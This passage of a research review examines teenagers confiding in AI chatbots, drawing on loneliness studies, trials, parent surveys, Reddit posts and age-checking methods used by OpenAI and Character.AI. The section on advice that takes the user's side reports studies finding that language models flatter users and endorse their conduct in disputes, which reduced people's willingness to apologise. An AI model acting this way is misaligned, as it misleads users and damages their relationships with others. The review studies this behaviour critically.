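The first of these correlations is partly a result of how the questions were worded. Respondents were asked whether they met people less because they often chatted with AI, and someone who rarely chats with AI can hardly agree with that. Xiao acknowledges this overlap. Respondents were also asked how often they saw friends or family in person. That question does not mention AI, and the answers had a correlation of only −0.11 with companionship use. Companionship use accounts for about 20% of the variation in perceived displacement, but only about 1% of the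 variation in how often respondents saw friends or family in person. Neither figure shows a change over time, but the second is the better guide to actual contact.

### Loneliness over months

Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people, with an average age of 40, answered at least once, and 979 answered all four times. In each round, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, such as for regular conversation or advice on life decisions.

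| Measure of loneliness | Lonelier people later used chatbots more | People who used chatbots more were later lonelier |
|---|---|---|
| One question on feeling emotionally isolated | Yes | Yes |
| A broader measure of social connection | Yes | No |

Selection is the firmer finding because it appears with both measures. The evidence that chatbots make people lonelier depends on a single question, and answers to one question can easily shift with mood. The broader measure is more stable, so it may change too slowly to show an effect within four months. Alternatively, the link with emotional isolation may be due to chance, which is more likely in exploratory analyses like these. Folk and Dunn themselves urge caution.

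Chatbot use did not rise after major life events such as a breakup or a move. This rules out fairly well the explanation that such events both made people lonely and drove them to chatbots. However, neither measure records whether people confided in anyone.

Hu surveyed a group closer in age to teenagers, 1,200 Chinese vocational students aged 17 to 24, with an average age of 19. They answered three times in one semester, about eight weeks apart. Hu asked how supported they felt by AI chat tools, for instance whether they felt cared for when using them. Students who felt more supported in the second round were less lonely in the third. A student one standard deviation higher in AI support was expected to be 0.17 standard deviations less lonely, or about 0.9 points lower on a loneliness scale from 8 to 32. Between the first and second rounds, the link was much weaker and could have been due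 to chance.

Students who felt more supported by AI were more anxious about social situations eight weeks later, by about 0.16 standard deviations in both intervals, and the more anxious students then became lonelier. Average anxiety fell considerably between the first two rounds, so in that interval it fell less among students who felt more supported by AI. Perhaps these students got less practice with people, but shy students may also find AI especially comforting. Hu tried to separate these explanations with a random intercept, but the model gave no stable solution.

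The drop in loneliness occurred mainly among students who already had good support from family and friends. Among those with little support, feeling supported by AI made almost no difference to later loneliness. This casts some doubt on the hope that chatbots will help people who have nobody, though Hu found no sign that chatbots made these students lonelier. Support from people at the start of the semester predicted loneliness at the end more than twice as strongly as support from AI did.

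*Living with AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues' second study of Character.AI users, linked continued AI companionship to less human interaction, and less human interaction to lower well-being. However, the users who kept up their AI companionship may have spent less time with people all along.

Anne Maheux of the University of North Carolina, who led the analysis of children's device logs, told NPR in October 2026 that preliminary data suggest children with worse mental health seek out AI, and that AI may then add to their difficulties. Her team's study of middle-school pupils in one state was still unpublished at the time, so other researchers could not yet judge how strong either link was.

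### Relief after a single conversation

A chatbot can comfort someone in the moment even if it doesn't make them less lonely in the long run. Xiao cites evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the moment. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, describes a study in which some students who used chatbots built on GPT-3, an early large language model, felt supported and less lonely, but also worried about privacy and relying on the chatbots too much. The Jed Foundation reports that short-term relief was common among the young people in Surgo Health's survey but did not consistently lead to a good experience over time.

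This relief is valuable in itself. A boy who calms down at two in the morning and gets some sleep has benefited, though a later loneliness questionnaire may not detect it. The relief may also affect whether chatbots displace human support, because people tend to go back to whatever helped.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) tests that possibility in experiments. Participants had a conversation of about a dozen exchanges with either an AI or a human stranger, then rated it and said which they would prefer for a future significant emotional experience. According to the paper's full title, AI support was better only when participants had chosen it, but it shifted preferences "even when it is not". So people who had not chosen an AI also became more inclined to choose one next time, even though they got no more from it than others got from a stranger.

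A shift in preference could be a first step towards AI replacing human support. However, the participants stated their preference straight after the conversation, and nobody observed whom they later confided in. They were also choosing between an AI and a stranger. A teenager who has fallen out with her best friend would more often be choosing between an AI and her mother, and she may not prefer the AI to her mother even if she prefers it to a stranger.

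### Trials lasting several weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial that measured participants' contact with other people. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked 981 adults with an average age of 40 to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also assigned each participant to have open-ended conversations, personal ones (such as what the participant was grateful for) or non-personal ones (such as how historical events shaped technology).

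Over the four weeks, participants on average became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less with family and friends. The study cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change, because every participant had one and there was no comparison group. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

Their most quoted result is that participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier (0.03) and socialised less (−0.05) than others who began with the same scores. But participants chose how long to chat, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28, so selection could explain the result. For example, someone whose friends were away that month may have had more time for ChatGPT and fewer people to see.

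The random assignment does help with comparisons between groups. Participants assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those who used either voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed. These differences in loneliness were a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Fang and colleagues also adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which can bias comparisons even in a randomised trial because the assigned version affected how long people used it. People talked to the expressive voice for about six minutes a day and typed for about four. None of the group differences gives clear evidence that one kind of chatbot or conversation made people see more or less of others, though the expressive voice may have led to a little more socialising.

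A second trial also found personal conversations slightly less beneficial than political ones. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants who discussed emotional issues with an AI for a month had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed politics. Compared with a single conversation, a month of emotional conversations made no difference to emotional health, while a month of political ones raised it by 0.09 standard deviations. This suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm but the political ones helped slightly. These results concern emotional health rather than human support, and do not show whether participants talked less to their families.

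The most useful way to test whether companions displace human support is to compare their users with people who have no companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with people. This result counts equally against the claims that companions quickly damage relationships and that they cure loneliness.

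However, a trial of this size can only rule out fairly large effects. It would usually miss a difference smaller than 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, depending on how closely people's final scores follow their starting ones, and the effects in the two larger trials were well below that range. Within the companion group, people who wanted social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human felt it had a greater effect on their dealings with people. Guingrich and Graziano did not assign people's desire for connection or how human they found the chatbot, so later research would need to test whether one affects the other. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that in a follow-up four weeks after the trial, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

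### Measures of human contact

Seven of these studies recorded something about contact with people or support from them.

| Study | Ages | What it recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rithm survey, as Freeland Fisher reports it | 13–24 | Always having someone to turn to, once | True of most social processors and 7% of private processors |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Adults | Size of close network, once | Slightly smaller among companionship users |
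| Xiao | 18–29 | How often people met friends or family, once | Slightly less often among heavier users |
| Hu | 17–24 | Perceived human support, in the first round only | No information on change |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Adults | Time with people, in the second survey only | Lower with continued companionship |
| Fang and colleagues | Adults, average 40 | Socialising, before and after | Lower among heavier users, with no clear difference between assigned groups |
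| Guingrich and Graziano | Adults | Relationships with people, over three weeks | No significant effect |

None of these studies measured what people told family and friends. The best evidence on that point in minors is still a single Digital Wellness Lab survey, which found that most teenagers who asked a chatbot for advice had also asked a parent or friend.

### From adults to teenagers

The adult results are most useful for interpreting studies of teenagers. If lonely adults seek out chatbots, lonely teenagers probably do too, so the Ontario and Jed Foundation figures likely owe a good deal to which teenagers choose to use chatbots. The effect sizes are much less certain to apply to teenagers. About 38% of the participants in the OpenAI and MIT trial were married and nearly half had full-time jobs, so a few minutes with ChatGPT would hardly disturb the daily company many of them had. Teenagers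 also see classmates and family every day, but their friendships are newer and they are still learning how to ask for help, so the same amount of chatting might affect them more.

Age may affect who benefits. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a single survey in Guangzhou, found that older people who used AI for companionship were less lonely, and that the link was stronger among those with fewer human ties. In Hu's younger sample, it was the students with more human support who became less lonely. The studies also differ in design, so the contrast may have other causes, but it is a reason not to assume that a benefit or harm in one age group will appear in another.

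Researchers in the trials also told people to use a chatbot, whereas teenagers decide for themselves. If AI support works better when people choose it, the trials may understate the relief that teenagers get. They may also understate how much chatbots replace human support, since an adult who chats for five minutes at a researcher's request has little reason to stop calling his friends.

Any average effect on teenagers could well be small. According to the meta-analysis of parental monitoring, disclosure to parents falls by about 0.15 standard deviations during adolescence anyway, several times the differences between assigned groups in the two larger trials. A family would notice almost nothing if disclosure changed by a few hundredths of a standard deviation. But an average that small could still include some teenagers who stop confiding in anyone, and researchers might look for them first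 among the private processors in the Rithm survey.

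## Consequences for parents and friends

When a teenager confides in a chatbot instead of a person, the parent or friend who would have listened is affected too, often without knowing it. There is less evidence about parents and friends than about the teenagers, and the best of it is a survey of parents and a comparison of what parents and teenagers write online. Experiments with adults show how a chatbot's advice can affect the other person in a quarrel.

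### What parents know and accept

Pew surveyed 1,458 teenagers and a parent of each, so their answers can be compared. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) report in *What parents say about their teen’s AI use* that 51% of parents said their teenager used chatbots, 18% said theirs did not, and about three in ten weren't sure. Of the teenagers, 64% said they used them. So in at least 13% of families, a teenager used chatbots and the parent wasn't sure or thought they didn't. That is about one in five of the teenagers who used chatbots, and the share is higher if some of the parents who said yes were wrong.

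Just over half of the parents had ever talked with their teenager about chatbots. Similarly, 56% of children in Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey said a parent had talked with them about using AI safely. These talks may have been about cheating or false information rather than feelings.

Parents were less accepting of more personal uses. About eight in ten would be OK with their teenager using a chatbot to search for information and six in ten to get help with schoolwork, but fewer than a third to have casual conversations. Only 18% would be OK with their teenager using one for emotional support or advice. BusinessGhana's *Parents think they know how kids use AI. They don't* reports that 58% of parents in Pew's survey were not OK with this use and 20% weren't sure. It was the only use that a majority rejected.

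McClain and colleagues found that 18% of parents accept teenagers using chatbots for emotional support and 12% of teenagers report doing so, but they report the two results separately, so the parents who accept it may not be the parents of the teenagers who do it. If the parents of these teenagers objected as often as other parents, about 7% of all families would include both a teenager who had sought emotional support from a chatbot and a parent who objected. Teenagers who expect their parents to object have a reason to keep quiet, which may help explain why 63.3% in the RAND survey had told no one that they had asked a chatbot for advice.

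Acceptance was highest in lower-income households, at three in ten. But parents with household incomes below $30,000 were less likely than those with higher incomes to have talked to their teenager about chatbots (43% compared with 56%). Some parents might therefore accept a kind of use they have never discussed with their child.

A European survey, *What Kids and Families Think About AI Across the EU* (Della Volpe, Arthur and colleagues, 2026), seems to show the opposite. Parents in Denmark, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain overestimated young people's emotional use of AI. A third of parents thought that young people used it for personal advice, compared with 18% of teenagers who reported doing so. For companionship, the figures were 20% and 5%. But the question was about kids and teens in general, and a parent who overestimates their use may still not know that their own son asks ChatGPT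 about his friends. Neither survey asked parents whether their own child had confided in a chatbot.

### What parents and teenagers write on Reddit

In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared what teenagers and parents write without being asked. They collected 3.2 million posts from two Reddit forums for teenagers and six for parents, written between January 2023 and mid-July 2026. They filtered the posts by keyword, then used a language model to select those about young people's use of AI companions, including general assistants used for support or role-play. This left 1,489 posts from the teenagers' forums and 139 from the parents'.

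The researchers developed 20 categories from earlier studies and from reading posts, then had a second model apply them. They checked its labels against 100 posts that two people had coded by hand. Agreement was good for most of the common categories but only moderate for emotional support as a benefit and for AI replacing human contact.

| What the post described | Teenagers' forums | Parents' forums |
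|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or personal advice | 31% | 19% |
| Use for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Benefit: emotional support or company | 27% | 5% |
| Risk: sexual or other age-inappropriate content | 6% | 47% |
| Risk: attachment or dependence | 19% | 16% |
| Risk: AI replacing contact with people | 9% | 9% |

Teenagers wrote about loneliness, falling in love with a companion, and chatbots that endorsed unrealistic body ideals. Some pointed out that a chatbot used as a therapist is not bound by confidentiality. Parents hardly mentioned any of this. They wrote about explicit messages they had found, and one worried that her daughter was learning from a bot what a relationship is. When parents described benefits, they mostly meant benefits for young children or for children with autism or ADHD.

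Parents and teenagers mentioned AI replacing human contact equally often. Parents feared that their children would stop talking to them, while teenagers described losing contact with friends and partners as well as with parents. One teenager felt in competition with Character.AI for a girlfriend's attention. Another found ChatGPT so much easier to talk to that they no longer told their parents or friends anything.

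Berkane and colleagues attribute the differences to what parents can see. A parent may notice that a child is up half the night, and sexual messages stand out in a chat log. But a complaint about a friend leaves no sign outside the chat, and a parent who scrolls past it will probably see nothing unusual. The responses parents reported fit this explanation. Parents described restricting access in 39% of the parenting posts and monitoring use in 37%, often by reading chats. They described talking to the child about rules or risks in 32%, but joining a conversation with the chatbot in only 3%.

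The difference may have other explanations. Parents tend to post on these forums when something has gone wrong, so they have little reason to post when a daughter feels better after a chat. Many of the parenting posts also concerned younger children, who may use chatbots differently. The 5% is only seven posts. The comparison is better evidence of what each group chooses to write about than of how often either thing happens.

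### When parents find out late or not at all

Parents learn most of what they know about their children's lives from what their children choose to tell them, so a parent who isn't told has to guess. Suppose the fifteen-year-old's quarrel gets worse and her friends begin to leave her out. She tells ChatGPT about it every evening. Her mother sees only that she is tired and doesn't want to go to school, concludes that she is on her phone too late, and starts taking it away at nine. That is sensible given what her mother knows, but it takes away the girl's one source of comfort and does nothing about the problem with her friends.

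If the mother knew the cause, she could do things a chatbot can't, such as speak to a teacher, ring another parent, make an appointment with a doctor or keep the weekend free. Some of this help works better early. Small confidences also help parents understand later trouble. A mother who heard about a quarrel in October has some idea why her daughter is staying in her room in November.

Parents may not learn that their child uses an AI companion until something has gone wrong. One parent in the Reddit posts found a companion app while searching a child's phone after an incident of self-harm. Parents who read the chats may also misjudge the risk. Berkane and colleagues cite a study in which parents treated single events, such as one mention of suicide or flirting, as high risk, while experts looked for patterns over time.

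However, many of these matters would never have reached a parent. Della Volpe and colleagues report that when teenagers in the four European countries face a difficult challenge, 46% first try to solve it themselves, 40% turn to friends, family or teachers, and 9% turn to AI. In Robb and Mann's American survey, 12% of companion users said they used one because they could say things they wouldn't tell friends or family. More may have felt this way, since respondents could pick only three reasons. If these teenagers are right that they wouldn't have told their family, their parents have lost no information on those subjects.

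Teenagers who say they wouldn't have turned to family or friends may be wrong, or right only for a while. A boy who at first tried to deal with a problem alone might have gone to his father two weeks later if a chatbot hadn't helped him carry on.

A chatbot can also enable a teenager to tell a parent something they could not have told them before. One teenager on Reddit recognised, with a chatbot's help, that what they had thought of as bullying was sexual assault. Someone who can name what happened may find it easier to tell a parent, or may feel that telling the chatbot was enough. Berkane and colleagues don't report what this teenager did next.

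### Friends who are not asked for help

Friends can rarely do as much as parents about a problem, but their relationship with the teenager has more to lose, because friendship depends on confiding in each other. When a girl's friend asks her for help, she learns that her friend trusts her, and she may find it easier to ask for help herself next time. If the friend takes her troubles to a chatbot instead, both girls miss this. Hopelab and its partners also ask how it affects young people when their friends don't seek them out or need them, but they could not answer this from their interviews with chatbot users.

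One young Black woman in those interviews talked to ChatGPT about racial slights because her best friend, who was white, would not have understood. This spared her from having to explain, and perhaps from a hurtful reply. But her friend didn't hear about an important part of her life and had no chance to understand it better. Another woman was glad she had not told her best friend everything, because the friend tended to treat her worries as a joke. It is hard to argue that she should have kept trying to confide in her for the friend's sake.

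Overburdened friends can benefit when someone confides in a chatbot instead. The young adult whose friend could not bear to hear about relationship troubles after a breakup was respecting a limit the friend had set. The friend was spared those conversations, and the friendship was probably under less strain. Teenagers on Reddit also mentioned sparing friends, but rarely. Only 19 of their 1,489 posts described AI as a less risky outlet than a person for any reason.

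A teenager who only assumes that she would be a burden gives her friend no say, and the friend might have been pleased to be asked. The friend may also notice that she hears less than she used to and conclude that the friendship is weakening. In the Dutch study of co-rumination, talking over problems more than usual was associated with better friendships and not with worse mood, so a teenager who avoids such talks to protect her friends may lose more than they gain.

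Friends whom a teenager still confides in may also be affected. The teenager may expect them to reply as fast as a chatbot, like the interviewee who became irritated by friends' slow replies. Friends also lose some control over what they said in confidence if the teenager shares it with a chatbot. The girl who pasted her friend's messages into ChatGPT gave the friend's words to a company. Of the children Common Sense Media surveyed, 71% knew that chatbots may use what people tell them for training. But the friend didn't choose to share the messages with the company and may never learn that it has them.

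### Advice that takes the user's side

When a teenager asks a chatbot about a quarrel with a friend, the advice can also affect the friend. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that 11 language models approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. The models were also given 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone had described a conflict and other readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. On average, they took the poster's side in 51% of these cases. The tests date from March to August 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

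The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of such approval. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which readers had blamed the poster but the model GPT-4o had not. Each participant then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict, such as one in which they had excluded someone, and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and morally acceptable or unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

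Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had been in the right and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. Cheng and colleagues combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows the difference in average ratings between people who received approval and people who received disapproval.

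| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply presented as human or as AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. Those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in 75% of cases, compared with 50% for those who had read an approving one. One possible reason is that the approving replies less often mentioned the other person or considered their point of view.

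The effect did not shrink when the chatbot's tone was colder or when participants knew that the reply came from an AI. A chatbot with a transparent style could therefore damage a friendship as much as one with a relational style if it tells the user that she was right. Users may not object, since participants rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to return to the chatbot that gave them.

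The experiments had no neutral group, so they cannot show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. Being condemned by a chatbot may make people readier to apologise than they would be without any advice. In the third experiment nobody had established who was at fault, so the disapproving chatbot may also have persuaded some people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. Such advice would be bad for a teenager whose friends are bullying her.

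The experiments provide no direct evidence about minors. The participants were Americans with an average age of 38, recruited through Prolific, a paid research platform that registers only adults (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint). Teenagers might be more easily swayed, since they have had less practice at settling quarrels. On the other hand, they often see the friend again at school the next morning, which may push them to reconcile regardless of what a chatbot has said. The researchers also recorded only what people intended to do, and nobody checked whether anyone in the third experiment later apologised.

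If approval has a similar effect on teenagers, the fifteen-year-old's friend may wait for an apology that doesn't come. The friend may also have asked a chatbot and given it only her side. Each girl could then be more certain that the other should speak first.

### Rehearsing a conversation with a person

Chatbots can also help teenagers approach people. In the Hopelab interviews, young people said they had asked chatbots how to begin a difficult conversation at work and how to word an email to a grieving friend. Without that help, the friend may well have received a less kind message, or none at all.

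Robb and Mann's survey suggests that this kind of use is fairly common. Among companion users, 45% of girls and 34% of boys had used a skill in real life after practising it with a companion. For 11% of users, or about 8% of all the teenagers surveyed, the skill was apologising or resolving conflicts.

The children with the most to gain from practising social skills with AI also seem more likely to do it. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, 46% of AI users who were lonely at least sometimes had practised conversation or social skills with AI, compared with 36% of those who were hardly ever or never lonely. The share was 47% among those who found it very or pretty hard to make friends. Practice comes up much less on Reddit, where only eight of the teenagers' posts described it as a benefit. In one, a teenager who had rehearsed small talk and flirting in a dating simulator said they felt less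 nervous in person.

Research on adults at work gives some idea of the benefits and limits of rehearsing a conversation with AI. In *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025), managers liked trying out different approaches without being judged and seeing how the other person might react to each. But one said that getting better at the conversation itself requires looking someone in the eye and having it.

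Participants in *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?* (2025) disagreed about whether AI could give them realistic practice. They wanted it to challenge and frustrate them as a real opponent would, and one doubted that any AI could predict how they would react under stress. The paper also notes that practice in a simulation doesn't always carry over to real situations.

Practicing an apology with a sycophantic chatbot would be particularly unhelpful. If a girl asks it to play her friend, it has only her description to work from, and it may forgive her after one sentence. The real friend may be angry about something the girl left out. A chatbot that raised the friend's likely objections would prepare her better, though she might enjoy the conversation less.

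No published study appears to have recorded whether teenagers who rehearsed a particular conversation then had it. Robb and Mann come closest, but they asked about skills in general and relied on what teenagers remembered. Researchers could ask teenagers at the time of the rehearsal whom they planned to talk to and about what, then ask a week later whether they had the conversation. The researchers would also need to ask the parent or friend whether it took place and whether it helped.

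## How services establish that a user is a minor

Parents often don't know that their child confides in a chatbot, and the company running it may not know that the user is a minor. Most protections for teenagers apply only to accounts that the service treats as a minor's, so a fifteen-year-old mistaken for an adult doesn't get them. Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age or age range, from self-declaration to checking identity documents. More reliable methods generally collect more information about the user.

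### Asking for a date of birth

With self-declaration, the user enters a date of birth when opening an account, and the service accepts it without checking. This method collects very little personal data, but it fails whenever someone enters a false date. Hwb, the Welsh Government's education website, warned that new Character.AI users could easily enter a fake date of birth. The error also persists as the user gets older, so a girl who claimed to be 18 when she was 12 is recorded as 21 when she is 15.

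### Signals from phones and app stores

A phone's operating system can instead give apps the user's age bracket. Whoever sets up the phone enters the user's age, and the operating system converts it into a bracket. When the user opens an app, the app requests that bracket. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a California statute with four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. iPhone users can confirm their age group on the chat platform Discord in a similar way, without Apple sharing their exact date of birth.

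The age bracket a device sends to apps is only as accurate as the age entered during set-up. If a father set up a tablet for himself and his daughter now uses it, apps will treat her as an adult. A chatbot she opens in a web browser may receive no age signal. For such cases, California's proposed rules would accept facial analysis, government identification or cryptographic proof of age, but not self-declaration. This is a little inconsistent, because the device's age bracket may itself depend on an unverified age.

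### Predicting age from behaviour

A service can also infer age from how someone uses it. A model estimates how likely the user is to be under 18 from signals such as the hours when the account is active and the subjects the user raises. If the estimate passes a threshold, the service treats the account as a minor's. This method requires no action from the user, but the company has to analyse records of their activity.

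Such a model can easily mistake a teacher who asks about homework every evening for a pupil. It can also miss a teenager who writes like an adult or who, like most young users in Aura's device logs, spends too little time on AI apps to provide much data.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) tested how well chatbots can estimate a user's age from conversation alone. In 1,050 experiments between December 2025 and January 2026, researchers sent scripted messages to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, mostly written as if by children aged 5, 7, 9 or 11, and asked the chatbots how old the user was. When the messages stated an age, birthday or school year, the chatbots were right 93% to 99% of the time. When the messages contained only hints, such as a favourite cartoon or a sum from second grade, accuracy started at 19% and rose to 42% as the conversation went on.

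None of the chatbots blocked the supposed children, although the companies' policies barred under-13s, except on Google accounts that parents supervise. Some chatbots insisted that the user wasn't a child while replying in childish language. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, so real children might be easier or harder to recognise. Telling a seventeen-year-old from a nineteen-year-old is probably harder than recognising a child of nine, because the older two are more alike in their schoolwork, interests and vocabulary. But a company's own prediction model can draw on months of activity rather than one conversation.

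### Estimating age from a face

In facial age estimation, the user takes a live selfie, software checks that a real person is in front of the camera, and a model estimates the person's age from the face. The service or its contractor may receive the image, but the method doesn't require this. According to Discord's *Age Assurance Update FAQ*, its version runs entirely on the user's device, and Discord receives only the age group.

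The estimates can be off by several years, so services often set the threshold well above the legal age. Regula, a company that sells identity checks, gives the example of a threshold of 25 where the legal age is 18. Anyone with an estimated age of 25 or older passes, and everyone else needs a second check, such as a document. The American standards agency NIST independently tests vendors' software and publishes the proportion of people of a given age that each program places above a threshold.

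In NIST's tests of age estimation software, a false positive is a minor whom the software judges to be at least 25. False positive rates in the first round, in 2024, ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, as Biometric Update reported. In a later NIST report, the lowest rate was 1.7%, with a margin of one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Differences between demographic groups were also shrinking. The best result was from the vendor Dermalog, so it does not show the accuracy of Persona, which checks ages for both OpenAI and Character.AI.

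Software with these error rates can still confuse people just under 18 with people just over it. For example, errors that followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of four years would produce a false positive rate close to NIST's best. With those errors and a threshold of 18, the software would take about 40% of seventeen-year-olds for adults and 40% of nineteen-year-olds for minors. With a threshold of 25, only about 2% of seventeen-year-olds would pass, but 93% of nineteen-year-olds would need a second check. A selfie check with the higher threshold would therefore lead to a request for a document for most people near 18.

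### Documents, bank cards and phone records

In an identity check, the user submits a photograph of a passport, driving licence or similar document. The checking company tests whether the document is genuine, reads the date of birth and usually compares the photo with a selfie. This is the most reliable way to establish an age, but the company collects the user's name, face and date of birth together. The check fails for people whose photo the system can't match or who have no document, and younger teenagers are less likely than adults to carry one.

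Persona's *Verifying Age* also lists checks of credit cards and mobile network records. These checks depend on the customer being an adult, so they show the age of the card or contract holder. The contract holder may be a parent if a family shares one phone contract.

### Errors among 1,000 users

An accuracy figure can be misleading when most users are adults. If a service has 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and its classifier is right 90% of the time for both minors and adults, it finds 90 of the minors and misses 10. It also wrongly restricts 90 of the 900 adults, so half of the 180 users it restricts are adults.

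The company can change the balance by moving the threshold, which is the estimated probability at which the classifier labels someone a minor. The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows show how the same classifier's results might change with a lower or higher threshold.

| How sure the classifier must be | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted | Adults as a share of those restricted |
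|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sure | 98 | 2 | 270 | 73% |
| As in the example | 90 | 10 | 90 | 50% |
| More sure | 70 | 30 | 18 | 20% |

With the lower threshold, the service finds eight more minors and restricts 180 more adults. Only a better classifier or more information about the users would reduce both kinds of error.

The share of restricted users who are adults also depends on how many users are minors. If 500 of the 1,000 were minors, the classifier in the example would find 450 of them and wrongly restrict 50 adults, so only a tenth of the restricted users would be adults. On a service for the general public, most people who complain about age checks could well be adults even if the system works as intended.

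### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI says it predicts a user's age from how long the account has existed, when it is active, how its use changes over time and what age the user has stated (*Our approach to age prediction*, January 2026). Its current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, in a version called ChatGPT for Teens (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). A prediction can override the date of birth the user entered, and the prediction can change later.

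When a new prediction moves an adult into the teen version, they get an email and a prompt to verify their age. They do this in their account settings through Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government document or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the selfie or document, and then stops running age prediction on the account. In January OpenAI promised that wrongly classified users would always have a fast, simple way to restore full access. OpenAI now says on its help page that verification isn't available for every account, though adults moved by a new prediction can use it at any time.

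A teenager whom ChatGPT has moved to the adult version can also select an option saying they are under 18 and verify their age to keep the protections. OpenAI states that a parent can't do this for them. But teenagers who have gained features have little reason to report the mistake, unlike adults who have lost them.

OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rate. The best-known figure, from a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, is that the system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder adds that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week, which would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. The 12% figure dates from early 2026, and the system may have improved since. It also doesn't cover adults classified as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s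 new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults have complained of being placed in teen mode, but there is no way to tell from such complaints how common this is.

The 12% may also be too low for teenagers who registered as adults, the group for whom age prediction matters most. If it includes teenagers who gave their true age, whom the system hardly needs to detect, the rate among those who registered as adults must be higher. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, suggests that it could be much higher. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media and takes some funding from AI companies. Its testers spent many days using accounts registered to adults, and none switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

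The assessment's summary does not give the number of accounts, and testers may not use a chatbot as teenagers do. OpenAI's model may also need a longer history before it overrides a stated age. Still, the chatbot had the most direct evidence possible of the user's age, and this apparently made no difference to the account. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that it defaults to the safer version when it isn't confident about someone's age.

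### Character.AI's age checks

Character.AI announced its age-estimation system in October 2025, together with a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s. According to techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, the company's own model estimates age partly from the kinds of characters a user chooses to chat with, combined with other data from the site or third parties. According to an employee's account reported by PiunikaWeb, users whom the system predicts to be under 18 go straight into the restricted version, and to get out they submit a selfie to Persona, then an identity document if the selfie isn't conclusive.

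In November 2025, some adults were classified as minors and had no option to verify their age, PiunikaWeb reported. Character.AI told them to submit a support ticket, and verification was then available only in the United States. No error rate for the model appears to be public.

About a tenth of Character.AI's 20 million users were minors when it announced the ban, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A classifier that was right 90% of the time for both minors and adults would have missed about 200,000 minors and restricted about 1.8 million adults. If the count of minors relied on stated ages, the true number was probably higher.

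It is uncertain how long these checks will remain in use, because Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company says that the platform is still running but will close if no suitable buyer appears. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety, age checks and privacy.

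### The dispute over privacy

An age prediction system may need to register that a girl confides in a chatbot late at night, and what she writes about, to recognise that she is a minor. Critics can fairly object that this analyses the conversations it is meant to protect. OpenAI refers only to general topics, which is less intrusive than reading every message closely, but a topic such as sexuality or self-harm can still reveal a lot about her. More analysis may also improve predictions, as the five chatbots' guesses became more accurate during a conversation.

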